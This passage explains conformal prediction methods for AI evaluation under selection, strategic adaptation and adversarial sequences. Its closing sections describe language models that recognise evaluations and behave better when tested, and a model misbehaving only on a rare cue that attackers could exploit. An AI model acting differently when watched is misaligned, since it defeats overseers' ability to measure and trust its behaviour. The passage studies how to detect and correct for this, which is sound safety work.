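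A simpler method works if the selection program has no access to the calibration results. The evaluator trains the program on separate data and treats it as fixed. The new input is then independent of the calibration set, and the ordinary density-ratio theorem applies.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the main method on protein design. Other researchers had measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations of two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions, so the true brightness of every possible design was known. Fannjiang and colleagues fitted a regression to 96, 192 or 384 sequences, then drew a new sequence with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \times \text{predicted brightness})$. At $\lambda = 6$, a sequence is about 400 times as likely to be chosen as one whose predicted brightness is one unit lower. For blue fluorescence, coverage stayed close to its 90% target and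 never exceeded 92.4%.

Strong selection made the intervals less useful. With 96 sequences and $\lambda$ at 4 or 6, many intervals contained the whole range of measured brightness. In a second experiment, on a viral protein, more than 17% of the designed sequences got infinite prediction sets at the strongest selection setting. A red-teaming program that always picks the prompt with the highest predicted severity would have the same problem. It would almost never have picked one of the tested prompts instead, so nearly all the weight would fall on the new prompt.

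In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), Prinster, Stanton and colleagues extend the idea to any joint distribution with a density. The weight of each input is the total probability density of all orderings that put it last, divided by the total for all orderings. This requires no form of exchangeability, but the evaluator would have to know the probability density of every ordering. With 999 tests and one new input, there are 1,000! orderings, a number with 2,568 digits.

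The calculation is easier when a program starts from random tests and then chooses each prompt using all earlier results. The outcome probabilities cancel again, leaving only the program's selection probabilities. With 999 initial tests, the third selected prompt still requires about a billion terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore use only the most recent selection steps. Using two steps requires about a million terms, but the exact guarantee no longer holds.

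In their protein experiments with a neural network, the three- and four-step approximations kept coverage at its target over ten rounds of design, while the unweighted and one-step methods fell below it. A three-step version also kept coverage at its target through 70 rounds of active learning, which repeatedly collects labels for the inputs the model is least certain about. Some of the protein intervals were infinite unless there was a limit on how strongly the program could favour particular inputs.

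These methods suit automated testing, where the evaluator can record the selection probabilities. Human attackers don't supply theirs.

### People who adapt to the rule

When the selection rule is unknown, the evaluator can try to model what people want and what changes they can afford to make. A spammer, for example, rewrites a message so that a filter's prediction set no longer contains "spam". Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, calibrate against a set $\mathcal{D}$ of such changes, which also includes no change. As with a listed set of rewordings, they compute the threshold from each tested input's worst score. With $\Delta$ standing for a change and C for the prediction set, the guarantee is

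$$P\big(Y \in C(\Delta(X)) \text{ for every } \Delta \in \mathcal{D}\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The new element is a model of behaviour that generates the list of changes. In one version, a person changes input x to the x' that maximises

$$u(x') - \frac{c(x,x')}{\lambda},$$

where u is the benefit and c is the cost of the change. Values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 cover everything from no effort to the full response. Another version imitates trial and error by making several small random changes, keeping the best and repeating. Csillag and colleagues also suggest using language models to simulate how people would respond.

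The theory assumes that changing an input doesn't affect its true outcome. This is reasonable for spam, which is still spam after a rewrite, but not when the outcome is a language model's response, which depends on the prompt's wording. An evaluator would therefore have to run the model on every changed prompt.

The modelled changes also can't depend on the final threshold, though they can depend on the scoring rule. A partial solution is to include the best response to every threshold the evaluator might choose.

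If people respond differently from how they were modelled, coverage can fall by up to the average total variation distance between their actual changes and the closest modelled response. For example, if people follow the modelled response 90% of the time and do something unforeseen otherwise, a 90% coverage target guarantees only 80% coverage. If the actual and modelled changes are both deterministic and always differ, even slightly, the distance is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

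The experiments used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. One version of each model was trained normally, and the other was retrained repeatedly on strategically altered data. The table shows coverage, which had a target of 90%, under changes based on benefit and cost.

| Dataset | Training | Standard conformal coverage | Strategic conformal coverage | Increase in average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
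| Student dropout | Ordinary | 57% | 90% | 1.08 |
| Student dropout | Strategic | 76% | 91% | 0.52 |
| Spam | Ordinary | 15% | 91% | 1.06 |
| Spam | Strategic | 40% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Online shopping | Ordinary | 44% | 89% | 0.14 |
| Online shopping | Strategic | 64% | 89% | 0.08 |

The ordinary spam filter regained its coverage, but its average set grew by 1.06 labels, a large increase when a set can contain at most two. Retraining reduced this increase by about two thirds. Calibration used the same model of behaviour as the test, so these results confirm the theorem but don't show how well the method predicts real spammers. In a separate experiment, Csillag and colleagues varied the number of trial-and-error steps. Coverage held when people made less effort than expected, but generally failed when they made more, unless calibration had allowed for a lot.

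### Rules that change the population

A threshold can also change who uses a system and what they do with it. For instance, if a developer loosens a filter, more people may attempt the requests it used to block. Economists and statisticians call a prediction or rule performative when it changes the outcomes it is about.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, deal with this by loosening the rule in steps. They start from a setting that is certain to be safe, such as a filter that blocks everything. After each step, they collect n new outcomes under the current setting $\lambda_{t-1}$ and then choose the laxest setting $\lambda$ that satisfies

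$$\hat R_n(\lambda_{t-1}, \lambda) + c + \tau(\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda) \le \alpha.$$

The first term is the average loss that the new setting would have had on the latest data. The second is a margin for sampling error, and the third allows for the population's reaction to the change. The method stops when the next step would be too small to matter.

Suppose the filter's strictness runs from 1 (block everything) to 0, with alpha at 5%, a sampling margin of 1% and $\tau$ at 0.2. The developer grades the blocked responses privately and finds that lowering strictness to 0.84 would have let through harmful responses to 0.8% of prompts. The reaction term adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.84) = 3.2%. With the sampling margin, the total is exactly 5%, so the developer can move to 0.84. The next step starts from data collected at 0.84, so its reaction term covers only the change from 0.84.

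With probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting along the way has an expected loss of at most $\alpha$, so the developer never has to deploy a dangerous setting to learn that it is dangerous. The guarantee requires $\tau$ to exceed the population's true sensitivity, the most that the distribution of losses can change per unit of strictness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this sensitivity is usually unknown and suggest estimating it from knowledge of the field. If one small step attracts a large community of jailbreakers, the estimate could be much too low.

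A developer may instead retrain until the model and its users stop changing each other. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study coverage at this stable point. They assume that replacing one predictor with another changes the population by a total variation distance of at most L times the distance between the predictors. If a predictor is within $\varepsilon$ of the stable one, calibrating it on fresh data gives

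$$\text{coverage at the stable point} \ge 1-\alpha-L\varepsilon.$$

With L at 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.02, the loss is at most one percentage point.

Getting that close to the stable point takes more data as L rises. For a fixed amount of extra miscoverage, the required sample size grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-L)^2$, so it is about 4 times as large at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and about 100 times as large at L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and informative prediction sets for every population that satisfies the assumption.

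The impossibility proof compares two populations. In one, the failure rate is always slightly higher than the developer predicts, so repeated correction pushes it up to nearly 100%. In the other, it is slightly lower than predicted and falls to nearly zero. At any single prediction, the two populations differ so little that a fixed number of tests can't reliably distinguish them. A prediction set that is valid at both of these stable points must therefore contain both outcomes.

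In a lending example, L is a loan's effect on the probability of default, multiplied by the highest density of applicants near the cutoff. If a loan changes that probability by 30 percentage points and the density is at most 2, L is at most 0.6 and the data requirement rises up to about sixfold. For a chatbot, L would measure how users react to filters that nobody has deployed yet, so an evaluator can't estimate it from an ordinary test set.

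### Arbitrary sequences with revealed outcomes

If the evaluator learns each outcome before the next input arrives, a guarantee is possible without any model of the people who choose the inputs. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the miscoverage level after every round:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest score exceeded its threshold and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.45 percentage points, which raises the next threshold. Each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.05 points, so nine successes cancel one miss.

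For any sequence of inputs and outcomes, the average miss rate over T rounds satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

If $\alpha_1$ is also 10%, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.905/50, or 1.8 percentage points. The miss rate over those rounds is therefore between 8.2% and 11.8%, even if an attacker chooses every prompt after seeing all earlier results.

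The proof first shows that $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. When $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the method sets an infinite threshold, which can't be exceeded, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. When $\alpha_t$ goes above 1, every outcome counts as a miss, so $\alpha_t$ falls. Because $\alpha_t$ is also a running total of successes and misses, these bounds keep the proportions of successes and misses close to their targets.

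The guarantee is weak over short periods. After 1,000 rounds, the same settings still allow the miss rate to deviate from its target by up to 18 percentage points. A step size of 0.05 reduces this to 1.9 points, but three misses in a row can then take $\alpha_t$ from 10% to below zero and make the threshold infinite. For rare harms, with a target of 0.1% and a step size of 0.005, limiting the deviation to 0.1 points takes about 200,000 graded responses.

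Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on stock-market volatility and on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election. The non-adaptive method failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. In the election data, counties arrived by time zone from east to west, and non-adaptive coverage dropped when the time zone changed. With a step size of 0.005, the adaptive method stayed near its 90% target in both experiments. Stock prices and vote counts arrive automatically, but somebody has to grade a chatbot's responses. CoFact avoids this grading, but it has to assume covariate shift.

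### Where the failures fall

As with CoFact, failures can still cluster on the inputs that matter most, such as questions about medicines, even when the long-run average is correct. An attacker can also time an attack to follow a run of harmless prompts. After 200 in a row, the settings above raise $\alpha_t$ from 10% to 20%, which lowers the threshold.

Average coverage can hit its target even when the prediction sets are useless. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that a method could get 90% coverage without using any information about the inputs, by including every possible outcome in 90% of rounds and none in the other 10%.

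The MVP algorithm is designed to make coverage approach its target separately within each group of inputs that the evaluator names in advance. Groups can overlap, so one prompt can count as both medical and Spanish. Within each group, coverage must also approach the target among rounds whose thresholds fall in the same range. This rules out reaching the target on average by using an infinite threshold in some rounds and a threshold that covers nothing in the rest, because coverage would be 100% in the infinite-threshold rounds and zero in the others.

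MVP keeps a record of excess successes and misses for every combination of group and threshold range. When a prompt arrives, it combines the records of all groups containing the prompt. If every threshold range has had too many misses, it picks the highest threshold, and if every range has had too few, it picks the lowest. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring ranges with opposite errors and chooses randomly between two almost identical thresholds on either side of their border, with probabilities that make the expected corrections cancel. An attacker who doesn't know the random choice can't reliably make the errors grow, as long as the scores aren't concentrated at a single value.

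The bound on the error for a combination shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds it contains, but the constant is large. With 20 groups and 40 threshold ranges, the bound is still above 100% for a combination with 10,000 rounds. MVP performed far better than this in the experiments. When Bastani and colleagues added different amounts of noise to stock returns in 20 overlapping groups, MVP kept the correct coverage in each group, while adaptive conformal inference did not.

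In another test, the data came in order of increasing score, so each outcome was worse than all earlier ones. Ordinary split conformal prediction would have had zero coverage. Adaptive conformal inference kept the right average coverage, mainly by predicting the whole range on most days, while MVP's thresholds rose with the scores.

For an AI evaluator, MVP's main limitation is that it protects only the groups on its list. It can protect medical prompts if "medical" is listed, but nobody can list the group of prompts that use a trick not yet invented. MVP also requires the outcome of every round, and those outcomes arrive too late to prevent the first failures.

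### A model that behaves differently in tests

The tested model can also make a test less reliable. Language models can sometimes detect from a prompt that they are probably being evaluated, for example because the scenario is artificial or the files are obviously fake. If their behaviour depends on such cues, which is a form of evaluation awareness, good test results may not carry over to deployment.

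The assumption that outcomes for a given input stay the same can still hold in this case. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts that look like tests and 20% of prompts that don't, both in testing and in deployment. If all 999 tested prompts look like tests but only 5% of deployed prompts do, the test will find about one failure, while the deployed failure rate will be 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 20%, or about 19%.

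The covariate shift assumption holds exactly in this example, but overlap fails because prompts that don't look like tests had no chance of being tested. The test results are compatible with any deployed failure rate from almost zero to 95%, and no weighting can narrow that range. If the evaluator compares prompts only by topic, they may not see the problem in the weights, as in the file example.

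Including a few prompts that don't look like tests would help only a little. If 20 of the 999 tested prompts were of this kind, the effective sample size would be 22, and the evaluator would still need to know which prompts look like tests to the model.

If the evaluator records only the user's message as the input, but the model also sees a system prompt, a date and the results of tool calls, the same recorded input can get different responses in testing and deployment. Defining the input as the full context turns this change in outcomes into a change in the mix of inputs, but it also makes the lack of overlap between test and deployment inputs easier to see.

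Two measurements suggest that the problem is real. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish evaluation transcripts from deployment ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. Such remarks are only a rough measure of whether a model is responding to signs of a test, because its behaviour can depend on a cue it never mentions.

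The most direct remedy is to draw the test inputs from deployment. If the evaluator samples real prompts at random and reproduces their full context, tested and new inputs are exchangeable, and evaluation awareness can't bias the result. Grading a random sample of live responses works for the same reason. Reproducing the context is harder for agents, because repeating a task with live tools could delete real files or send real messages. Simulated tools avoid that harm but may give the model a cue that changes its behaviour.

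### What activation comparisons could reveal

An evaluator can look for this problem by comparing the model's activations on tested and deployed inputs. If a classifier can easily separate the two sets, the activations contain information the model could use to behave differently on each. But the difference may be harmless, such as prompt length.

A more specific comparison uses pairs of prompts that make the same request with and without signs of a test. The average difference between the model's activations on the two versions gives a direction that may represent those signs. The evaluator can then measure where ordinary tests and prompts from deployment lie along this direction. If the two groups cluster at opposite ends, the evaluator should rewrite the tests or use real traffic.

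Changing the activations provides stronger evidence than comparing them. If the evaluator suppresses the direction and the model starts to fail tests it used to pass, apparent signs of a test may have influenced its earlier behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, some misaligned behaviour became more common. The intervention may also damage unrelated abilities, so the evaluator needs to compare it with changes of similar size in other directions. The failure rate under the intervention applies to the modified model, so it can't be used as the failure rate in deployment.

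Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one. The evaluator may have chosen the wrong layer, or the relevant cue may appear only after several tool calls, in which case a comparison of activations from the end of the first prompt would miss it.

Random sampling can also miss rare cues that trigger bad behavior. Suppose a model behaves badly only when it sees a cue that occurs in one of every 100,000 prompts in deployment. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no prompt with the cue, so the model's activations on that sample would probably show nothing unusual. An attacker who discovers the cue could put it in every prompt.
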